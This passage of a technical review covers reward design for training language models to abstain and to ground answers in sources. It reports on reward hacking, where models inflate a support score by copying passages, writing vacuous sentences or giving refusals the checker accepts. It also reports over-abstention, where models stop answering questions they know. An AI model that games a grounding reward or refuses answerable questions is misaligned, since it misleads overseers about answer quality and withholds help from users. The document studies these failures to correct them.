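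For the two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested, d is about 0.67 and f is about 0.11, which gives a penalty of about 1.8h per flag and an average penalty of 0.2h per supported claim. But a program can almost always find long verbatim matches with a source. This difference in detection alone could therefore justify a penalty for unsupported claims nearly twice as large as the one for copying.

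Raising the penalty for under-grounding also raises the reward for over-grounding, though, because checkers presumably flag good paraphrases by mistake more often than sentences copied word for word. If a copied sentence is never flagged and a paraphrase is flagged 11 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.2h higher for the paraphrase, although both are fully supported. Adding back 0.2h per sentence would cancel the average penalty on supported claims, but it would leave the gap between copying and paraphrasing unchanged and give each copied sentence a small net reward.

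A single multiplier also assumes that the checker misses claims at random. For the commercial checker whose detection rate varied from 37 to 84 percent between datasets, the right penalty would range from about 1.4h to 3.8h, even if its false-alarm rate stayed at 11 percent. If the checker never detects some type of claim, such as a plausible invented cause, no multiplier will deter it, because the penalty is never applied. In that case, a better checker would help more than a larger penalty.

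### Frequency and caution

The frequency of an error does not justify a larger penalty for it, because the total penalty already grows with each occurrence. If a model invents facts three times as often as it pastes text, and each error carries a penalty of 1, inventing already incurs three times the total penalty of pasting. Tripling the penalty for inventing would raise this to nine times, although each invention does no more harm than before.

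If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, λ should be 1 and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Raising λ to 3 because errors are common moves the break-even probability to 0.75, so the model declines questions that it has a 70 percent chance of answering correctly. At λ = 1, answering each of those questions would have been worth 0.4 on average. Frequency matters only if it changes the harm of each error, for example if readers forgive one invented fact but stop using the product after the third. In that case, the designer should measure the harm of the additional errors and set the penalty to match.

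Caution is a weaker justification than it seems, because a designer can easily apply it twice. Suppose the measured harm gives a λ of 3 and a break-even of 0.75. To be safe, the designer raises the threshold to 0.9, which is equivalent to raising λ to 9. If the designer then triples the penalty, again for safety, λ becomes 27 and the break-even rises to 0.96. The model would have to decline a question that it has a 95 percent chance of getting right. A designer can also count the same danger twice in the invented band, by raising its lower limit from 0.5 to 0.7 because unsupported claims are dangerous and then choosing a ratio of 3 for the same reason.

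Uncertainty about the harm doesn't justify an extra margin if the designer sets λ to the average harm. If an error does 1 unit of harm in nine cases out of ten and 21 units in the tenth, and the model can't tell the cases apart, the average is 3, so λ should be 3.

Overconfidence is a better reason for a margin, but only when the model compares its own confidence estimate with a stated threshold. If the model is right 75 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, a designer who wants a true threshold of 0.75 should state 0.9. During training, the penalty applies to actual errors, so it already penalizes overconfidence, and raising λ would penalize it a second time.

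### Correcting errors that training has reinforced

Penalties can also be unequal because some errors may interfere more with learning, regardless of how much harm they do. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, study this in mathematics, where GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gives every wrong answer in a group the same negative advantage. They found that a substantial fraction of wrong answers became much more probable during training. These answers take up probability that could have gone to other approaches, so the model gets better at its first attempt but explores fewer alternatives.

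Their method measures how far training has raised the probability of each wrong answer:

c = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

It then multiplies the answer's negative advantage by 1 + ln(1 + eᶜ). A wrong answer that training has reinforced, with c = 2, gets 3.13 times the usual penalty. One whose probability hasn't changed gets 1.69 times, and one whose probability has already fallen, with c = −3, gets 1.05 times. Correct answers keep their usual advantage.

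Xu and colleagues trained three models and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, averaging over five training runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and by at least one of 32 attempts:

| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with unequal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| | 32 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
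| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | 32 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| | 32 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the first-attempt score of all three models but lowered their score over 32 attempts. Unequal penalties raised the 32-attempt score by 2.2 to 3 points compared with ordinary GRPO. The paper describes this as expanding the model's reasoning boundary, which is too strong because both Qwen models ended less than a point above where they had started, and Llama remained more than three points below.

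It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from treating errors unequally. The formula increases every penalty, and none of the five methods in the main comparison increases all penalties by the same factor. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the length of the answer, so a value of 2 would mean that the average token had become more than seven times as probable. If typical values are closer to 0.1 and −0.1, the multipliers are 1.74 and 1.64, which is nearly a uniform increase. However, a variant that left the penalty unchanged for errors with c at or below zero scored 93.1 percent over 32 attempts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That is 1.8 of the 3 points gained by the full method, so increasing the penalty selectively probably accounts for some of the gain.

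These experiments compare one wrong answer with another and don't involve evidence, so they can't justify a larger penalty for under-grounding than for over-grounding. They suggest a narrower policy of penalising an unsupported claim more heavily if training has made the model more likely to produce it.

Even that policy could make a model abstain more often than the designer intended. The maths experiments avoid this risk because the model could only be right or wrong, with no option to abstain. If the multiplier in effect triples an error penalty of 1, the confidence at which answering breaks even with abstaining rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Large error penalties can also disrupt training itself, a problem that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses.

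## What happens when wrong answers cost more than abstentions in training?

When training penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions, models abstain more often, and the answers they still give are usually more accurate. How often they abstain is harder to control. Some models barely respond to the size of the penalty, while others stop answering questions they would have got right. The training algorithm partly explains this, because it can cancel the effect of the penalty's size and can leave a model stuck once it has almost stopped answering.

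### When the penalty equals the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and an error penalty of 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. They then tested the models on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B when it also received retrieved documents:

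| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Error penalty of 1 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Under the binary reward, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, so the model almost stopped abstaining. The model trained with the error penalty answered wrongly 28.9 percentage points less often than that model, and correctly 7.8 points less often. This is a net improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where the penalty reduced wrong answers from 50.1 to 14.6 percent and correct ones from 47.9 to 37.6 percent.

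Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with the same reward in *KARL*. They trained on Natural Questions, one of the four sets in the earlier tests, without retrieved documents. Abstentions rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell, and the models often ended up declining every question. When every response in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing from that group. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

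When wrong answers are penalized more than abstentions, the model can learn to abstain before it learns to find correct answers. One explanation is that, early in training, most groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage because it earns more than a wrong answer.

The remedy adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question's group of sampled answers. If at least one answer in the group is correct, the question counts as solvable, and an abstention loses 1, just as a wrong answer does. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1. An initial stage of training also uses a reward of 1 or 0 on part of the data. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0 in that stage, so a group made up only of these has no effect on training.

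| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Error penalty of 1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Changing reward | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

The changing reward preserved more correct answers than the fixed penalty but also allowed more wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels one correct answer, the changing reward scores 26.0 and the fixed penalty 23.4, so the fixed penalty did not do badly on the objective it trains for. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 83 percent of the questions after training with the fixed penalty, scored 6.8, compared with −26.0 under the binary reward. A high abstention rate alone therefore does not show that training has failed. A better sign of failure is that the model declines questions it would probably answer correctly.

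Using the changing reward also means giving up control of the break-even confidence. A question that the model gets right one time in five has an 83 percent chance of counting as solvable in a group of eight answers. If it does, the model loses as much for declining as for answering wrongly, although declining would be the better choice under an error penalty of 1.

Training can also make a model refuse more answerable questions when they are unlike those in training. *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on questions with documents, some of which lacked the answer. Refusing was correct only when the evidence was missing, and a needless refusal was penalized as much as a wrong answer. Even so, the average share of answerable questions that the model refused rose from 9.9 to 35.9 percent across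 four test sets. The share rose only from 7.5 to 11.4 percent on the set used for training, but from 9.2 to 64.2 percent on StrategyQA, whose questions need implicit reasoning steps. An extra reward for reasoning relevant to the question lowered the average to 28.2 percent.

### Varying the penalty

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns a, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. The effective error penalty is (1 + a)/(1 − a). They trained two small models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

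| Reward for abstaining | Effective error penalty | Break-even | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Each question has four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a blind guess did as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Granite declined every question and Qwen declined 41 percent. Before training, Granite got 46.8 percent right when it had to answer every question, well short of the 65 percent needed to break even. Qwen got 67.5 percent right, so it could answer every question and do no worse on average than by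 abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but the jump in Granite's abstention rate from 7 to 100 percent is too large to be chance.

The same reward can also have opposite effects on models that abstain at different rates before training. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths problems with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03 percent of problems, so only about one group of eight in 400 would contain an abstention, and GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. They then repeated the training, with the same reward, on a version of Granite that had first been trained on examples to say "I don't know" to problems it had previously got wrong. This version declined 81.2 percent of the problems and solved 8.6 percent.

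Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a wider range of penalties by training a separate model for each. Their main experiment used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with no penalty got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2 percent, and the models abstained on most of the hard puzzles but few of the easy ones.

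Larger penalties had less predictable effects. With a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97 percent of the easy puzzles by step 80, but only about 10 percent by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery with a penalty of 10 as evidence that the model was learning when to decline and had not lost the ability to solve the puzzles.

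They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems. The table compares three versions and scores each under two different penalties (the correct rates are approximate):

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

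Training with a penalty of 1 cut errors by nearly half and barely reduced correct answers. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points, but it also lowered the rate of correct answers by about 25 points. The increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Training a separate model for every level of risk is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, this model's abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It also scored slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the stated penalties.

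### How group normalisation cancels the penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, got an even worse result with a single model. They drew a random confidence threshold t for each training problem, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The trained model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once.

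He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, and a fraction f of its answers earn the higher one. Then the advantages are

higher reward: +√((1 − f)/f)

lower reward: −√(f/(1 − f))

The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. In a group of five abstentions and three wrong answers, for instance, each abstention has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong answer −1.29, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100. A milder penalty would therefore not weaken the push towards abstention in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

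*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) works out what happens when a model has almost stopped answering. Take a group with one answer and G − 1 abstentions. The answer earns r, which is 1 if it is correct and −λ if it is wrong, and the abstentions earn 0. The group's mean is r/G, so the answer differs from the mean by r(G − 1)/G and each abstention differs from it by −r/G. The variance is therefore

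σ² = [(r(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(r/G)²] / G = r²(G − 1)/G²

The standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, and dividing the answer's difference by it gives

A = [r(G − 1)/G] / [|r|√(G − 1)/G] = ±√(G − 1)

In a group of G = 8, a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one has −2.65, whatever the value of λ. If the model is right with probability p, the average advantage of answering is (2p − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive when p exceeds 0.5. The training signal is therefore the same as it would be with λ = 1.

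With λ = 4.5, the designer wants the model to answer only when it has at least an 82 percent chance of being right. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance on some question. While it answers that question often, many groups contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so the full penalty counts and training makes answering less likely. Once answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, training makes answering more likely again. In the paper's analysis, the answer rate settles at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. Group size then determines how often the model answers the question, although the designer chose λ for that purpose.

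He and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but do not divide by its standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty, but prompts with high targets then dominate training, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9 and only 0.11 at a target of 0.1. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t limits the imbalance without changing the break-even confidence, since a correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and an abstention still earns 0. Applying this scaling from the start weakened the signal so much that the model failed to distinguish the targets, while omitting it made abstention rates fluctuate sharply, so they phase it in gradually during training.

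Putting the division back made the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 almost identical again, which is good evidence that normalisation caused the earlier failure. But the model still did not meet every target without it. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model got about 5 percent right when it had to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by 0.38 on average, hardly better than the 0.39 for a model without abstention training.

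### How a model can stop answering questions it knows

Removing the division doesn't rule out a collapse into abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* identifies a separate cause in treating abstention as one of the model's possible actions.

Let s be the probability that the model answers a question. Training does not change s directly. It changes an underlying number v, which can take any value, and s is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). With an error penalty of λ, the average reward on the question is s times m, where m = (1 + λ)p − λ is the average gain from answering. The effect of a small change in v on the average reward is

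s(1 − s) × m

The KL penalty should pull the model back as it moves away from its original behaviour. If v₀ is the starting value of v, the strength of that pull is

s(1 − s) × (v₀ − v)

times the penalty's weight. Both expressions contain s(1 − s), which approaches zero as s does. The distance v₀ − v grows as the model moves away, but s(1 − s) shrinks much faster.

Consider a question that the model has a 90 percent chance of getting right, with λ = 4.5, so that m is 0.45. The model starts out answering it 88 percent of the time. Both forces then favour answering, but they fade together:

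| Probability of answering | s(1 − s) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.065 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.0011 |

An intuitive reason why a model that abstains may keep abstaining is that it learns only from the text it samples. If it almost never samples an answer, it almost never earns a reward for answering, and the KL penalty almost never applies to the missing answers. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, would keep pulling the model back toward the original, but this version is not commonly used.

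This explains why a model might keep abstaining, but not why it would stop answering a question with a positive m. In the paper's analysis, a model stops answering such a question only when three conditions hold.

Answering every question must lose reward on average. Suppose half of the questions are like the one in the table, and the model has a 20 percent chance of answering each of the others correctly. Answering one of these harder questions loses 3.4 on average, while answering one of the easier ones gains 0.45.

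The questions must also share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones. With a shared v, the hard questions push it down over seven times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. The analysis lets the model separate the questions using an internal confidence signal, but assumes this signal has a limited range. The model therefore learns the separation slowly, while its overall tendency to answer falls quickly.

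Finally, the model must choose between answering and abstaining during training. If it has to answer every time, s cannot fall.

The KL penalty does little to prevent the collapse into abstention. If a model initially answers 88 percent of the time, abstaining on everything incurs a total KL penalty of about 2.1 before weighting. With the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is less than 0.09, while abstaining avoids an average loss of about 1.3 per question. The average reward also rises from −1.3 towards 0 as the model stops answering, which can be mistaken for progress.

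### The collapse in real models

The paper's experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, in three runs with different random seeds. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "decline", so the experimenters could read the exact probability that it would answer. They mixed questions the model could answer with questions it mostly could not, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy.

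The experimenters then tested the model on 500 held-out questions it knew well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 percent of these questions right, so it had lost only the tendency to answer, not the knowledge.

A control run supports the paper's account of the cause. With the reward signal removed from the hard questions and everything else the same, the median probability of answering the well-known questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the original run, the reward gradient was 0 and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control run was 108 at the same step.

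A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only 51 percent of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions it knew. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 recovered far sooner, perhaps because it never stopped answering as completely. At its lowest point it still answered 3 percent of the easy puzzles, which makes s(1 − s) about 300 times as large as at 0.0001.

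These full-model runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They show that a model can collapse without group normalisation, but do not test whether normalisation cancels λ. The evidence that it does comes from the algebra, an exact calculation over the possible groups, and a smaller experiment that trained only a four-parameter unit on top of a frozen model. In that experiment, once answers were rare, the update was the same size for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

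The results come from one family of models and short questions, and the experimenters built the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. Ordinary models also decline to answer in free text, where they don't have to choose between answering and abstaining at a single token. The paper did not test that case. A training set that the model mostly answers correctly should not cause this kind of collapse.

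Wei and colleagues, by contrast, reduced wrong answers without runaway abstention. The paper gives two reasons why this doesn't contradict its theory. Wei and colleagues set λ to 1, so replacing the designer's penalty with an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering all of them earned more reward on average than abstaining.

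The results before training only partly support the second reason. With documents, Llama-3.1-8B gave more correct than wrong answers on one of the four benchmarks, by 5.3 points, but across all four its wrong answers exceeded its correct ones by 16.4 points. These results are for test questions, and the training mixture may have been easier. A λ of 1 also doesn't guarantee that models will keep answering, since Gao and colleagues saw models stop at that penalty.

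### Training a confidence report instead

The paper's proposed repair is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Only when people use the system does a separate rule withhold answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The training reward is

α × (1 if correct) + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, a small increase in c changes the average reward at a rate of 2(p − c). This does not fade when the model reports a very low confidence, so a model that is too cautious still has a strong incentive to correct itself.

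The separate reward for correctness, α, is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. A model that accurately reports a 40 percent chance of being right loses 0.24 on average, while one that accurately reports a 10 percent chance loses only 0.09. A model could therefore raise its score by getting difficult questions wrong more reliably. With α above 1, higher accuracy always increases the expected reward. The experiments used an α of 2.

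On the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage (the share of questions the rule let it answer) from 47 to about 80 percent and its accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy, again in a single run. In both cases, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn to state its confidence in words equally well.

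Where training does not collapse, a confidence report has no clear advantage over direct abstention. He and colleagues compared their direct-abstention method with a model that states its confidence in words. They scored both across a range of targets t, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the confidence report scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), but direct abstention scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). The larger model also stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so all thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 produced the same behaviour. In a similar comparison on maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that direct abstention scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty, especially a large one.

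## How do models raise a grounding score without grounding better?

A model can avoid a penalty without getting better at the task by abstaining. If the reward is the support share, the model can also copy sentences from the passages, write sentences that say too little to be wrong, or leave out whatever is hard to support. Pham and colleagues observed all of this when they trained models on the support share, and designed a replacement reward that gives these shortcuts no credit.

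### Why copying raises the support share

They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Every other sentence counts as self-written. Suppose an answer has n sentences and a share ρ of them are copied. If the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the self-written ones, the answer contains nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a supported sentences. Dividing by n gives the support share:

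R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences score s_c = 0.95 on average and the model's own sentences score s_a = 0.80, an answer that copies 40 percent of its sentences scores 0.86 on average. Copying 73 percent raises the score to 0.91, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. In a ten-sentence answer, replacing one of the model's own sentences with a copied one adds 0.015 to the score on average.

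That is a small gain, but GRPO ranks answers to the same question against each other, so a small, consistent advantage can steer training. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from untrained models and found that answers that copied more earned more reward, for every model and dataset they tried. Picking the highest-scoring answer of the eight was enough to increase copying.

The gap between s_c and s_a is widest where a good answer takes the most writing. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences the model Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2 percent of those it copied. On ELI5, whose questions ask for plain explanations, it rejected 23.9 and 3.0 percent. Humans who labeled a separate collection of answers, RAGTruth, also found more errors in self-written sentences (12.2 percent) than in copied ones (1.9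 percent). It is therefore correct for the checker to score copied sentences higher. But their support comes from the source, so rewarding that support doesn't teach the model to write reliable sentences of its own.

### Training on the support share alone

The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B performed on ASQA when Pham and colleagues trained it to raise its support share. All columns except length are percentages. A sentence is empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question. The column for empty sentences gives their share of the supported self-written sentences. The last column gives the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

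| Training | Support share | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

After plain GRPO, 81 percent of the answers contained no sentences the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise in the score, because at the support rates measured before training, a fully copied answer would average 0.96, and the trained model reached 0.99. Its answers had also shrunk to about one sentence, so it presumably kept only the safest material.

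Llama-3.1-8B raised its score by writing vague sentences instead of copying. The copied share of its words fell from 45.5 to 4.6 percent, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These had a support share of 99.8 percent but contained only 0.5 percent of the expected answers. A pasted passage would have been more useful to readers because it would often have contained the answer.

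None of these runs rewarded correct answers, so they show what behaviour the support share encourages when it is the only thing rewarded. Rewarding correctness too would have discouraged both shortcuts, at least on questions where a program can check the answer.

Pham and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of finished answers to prefer one over the other, here the one with the higher support share. In one run, they used only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most two percentage points, but copying still rose from 38.8 to 44.9 percent of words. This is probably because the checker is more likely to accept wording close to the source, even in sentences that don't count as copied. It accepted 91 percent of the self-written sentences in the top third by similarity to the passages and 75 percent of those in the bottom third.

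### Why a copy penalty led to refusals

The obvious fix is to subtract λc from the support share, where c is the share of copied words and λ is the size of the penalty. Pham and colleagues set λ to each model's gap between s_c and s_a, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B on the training questions. At that value, copied sentences no longer score higher than self-written ones on average. In the example above, λ would be 0.15, and a copied sentence would score 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, the same as a self-written one.

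A refusal avoids both problems. The sentence "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" copies nothing, and the checker evidently accepted most sentences like it. The trained model refused 64.5 percent of the ASQA questions and 95 percent of the ELI5 questions. Its support share on ASQA was still 92 percent, which would be impossible if refusals scored zero. An accepted refusal therefore earns 1, while copying and writing each earn about 0.80. Across all models and datasets, a judge model rated the passages as fully or partly answering the question in 47 percent of the refusals under this penalty.

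The effect was much weaker in the Llama models. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose only from 4.7 to 7.0 percent, though its answers shrank from 50 to 40 words. Pham and colleagues tested one value of λ per model, so a smaller penalty might have worked better. Group normalisation makes this less likely. If all eight answers in a group are fully supported, their rewards differ only because of copying, and normalisation cancels the size of λ.

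The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but it didn't stop the drift towards refusals and emptier answers. In theory, the best model under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and then rescales. At the weight of 0.04 used here, this multiplier is about 148 times larger for an accepted refusal that scores 1 than for an answer that scores 0.8. Raising β to 0.4 reduces that ratio to 1.65, but it does the same for an answer that scores 1 because it is better grounded, so a higher weight also slows useful changes.

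### Crediting only grounded sentences that the model wrote

Pham and colleagues call their replacement Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if it is not copied, the checker rejects it when given the question alone, and the checker accepts it when given the passages. The credit rises with the checker's probability, up to 1. Copied, empty and unsupported sentences all earn zero, so the penalty ratio between inventing and copying is 1.

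ASC also changes what GRPO compares. It pools all the sentences from all the answers to a question and normalises their credits together, so each sentence has its own advantage. To see the difference, take two answers to the question of why the city closed the footbridge, and assume a checker that makes no errors:

| Answer | Sentence | Type | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
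| A | "The city shut the bridge." | Empty | +1 | −0.82 |
| A | "In March 2019 inspectors found corrosion in two of them, and the city closed the bridge that week." | Copied | +1 | −0.82 |
| A | "Two of its cables had rusted." | Grounded | +1 | +1.22 |
| B | "Inspectors had found rust in half of the cables." | Grounded | −1 | +1.22 |
| B | "Road salt had caused the damage." | Unsupported | −1 | −0.82 |

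Answer A has a support share of 1 and answer B has 0.5, so GRPO reinforces everything in A and discourages everything in B, including its grounded sentence. Deleting the road-salt sentence would raise B's score to 1, so training on the support share favours shorter answers. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage in real samples from untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0 percent of the copied ones and 75.5 percent of the grounded self-written ones. Training on the support share therefore barely favours writing over copying.

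The experiments cover four models and five datasets, three of which the models never saw in training. The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five datasets. The "sentence reward" also compares individual sentences, but it credits every sentence the checker accepts, including copied and empty ones.

| Training | Self-written sentences without support | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
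|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the model's output contains hardly any claims. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38 percent and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46 percent. The tests for copying and emptiness both seem necessary. Without the copying test, the share of copied words rose to 33.3 percent, and without the emptiness test, the error rate on one of the unseen datasets rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent.

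ASC mainly helps models write more grounded sentences of their own, rather than make fewer errors per sentence. On the other three models, the plain sentence reward had a slightly lower error rate on average than ASC, for instance 4.5 against 5.4 percent on Qwen3.5-4B. Pham and colleagues discount those results because the sentence reward increased copying, and they count a rise in copying of more than 3 percentage points as a shortcut. With that threshold, ASC has the lowest error rate among methods without a shortcut in 18 of the 20 combinations, but with a threshold of 10 points it does so in only 8. A comparison that uses no threshold is more convincing. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other method had both a lower error rate than ASC and at least as many supported self-written sentences.

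Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. They checked one self-written sentence from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 ELI5 questions, before and after training with ASC, and the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the ASC-trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with 41 ties. This difference could easily be due to chance. Two judge models rated the answers about equal.

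The method makes models respond worse to questions that the passages don't answer. A refusal earns zero, the same as an invented claim, if the checker rejects it or accepts it from the question alone, so training doesn't encourage the model to refuse. According to the judge model, the passages lacked the answer to 85 percent of the questions that the untrained models declined, so most of those refusals were right. Models trained with ASC answered most of the declined questions. When the judge compared these answers with the original refusals, it preferred the ASC answers only 32 percent of the time.

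A close paraphrase can also pass the copying test, which only matches words. The models don't seem to have exploited this. After training with ASC, 9.2 percent of self-written sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and the limit of 0.5, down from 11.3 percent before. But training lasted only 922 steps, and a longer run would give a model more time to learn to exploit it.

### Copying the relevant evidence

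ASC treats all copied sentences alike, whether or not they answer the question. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful from useless copying in the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer when it works with very long documents.

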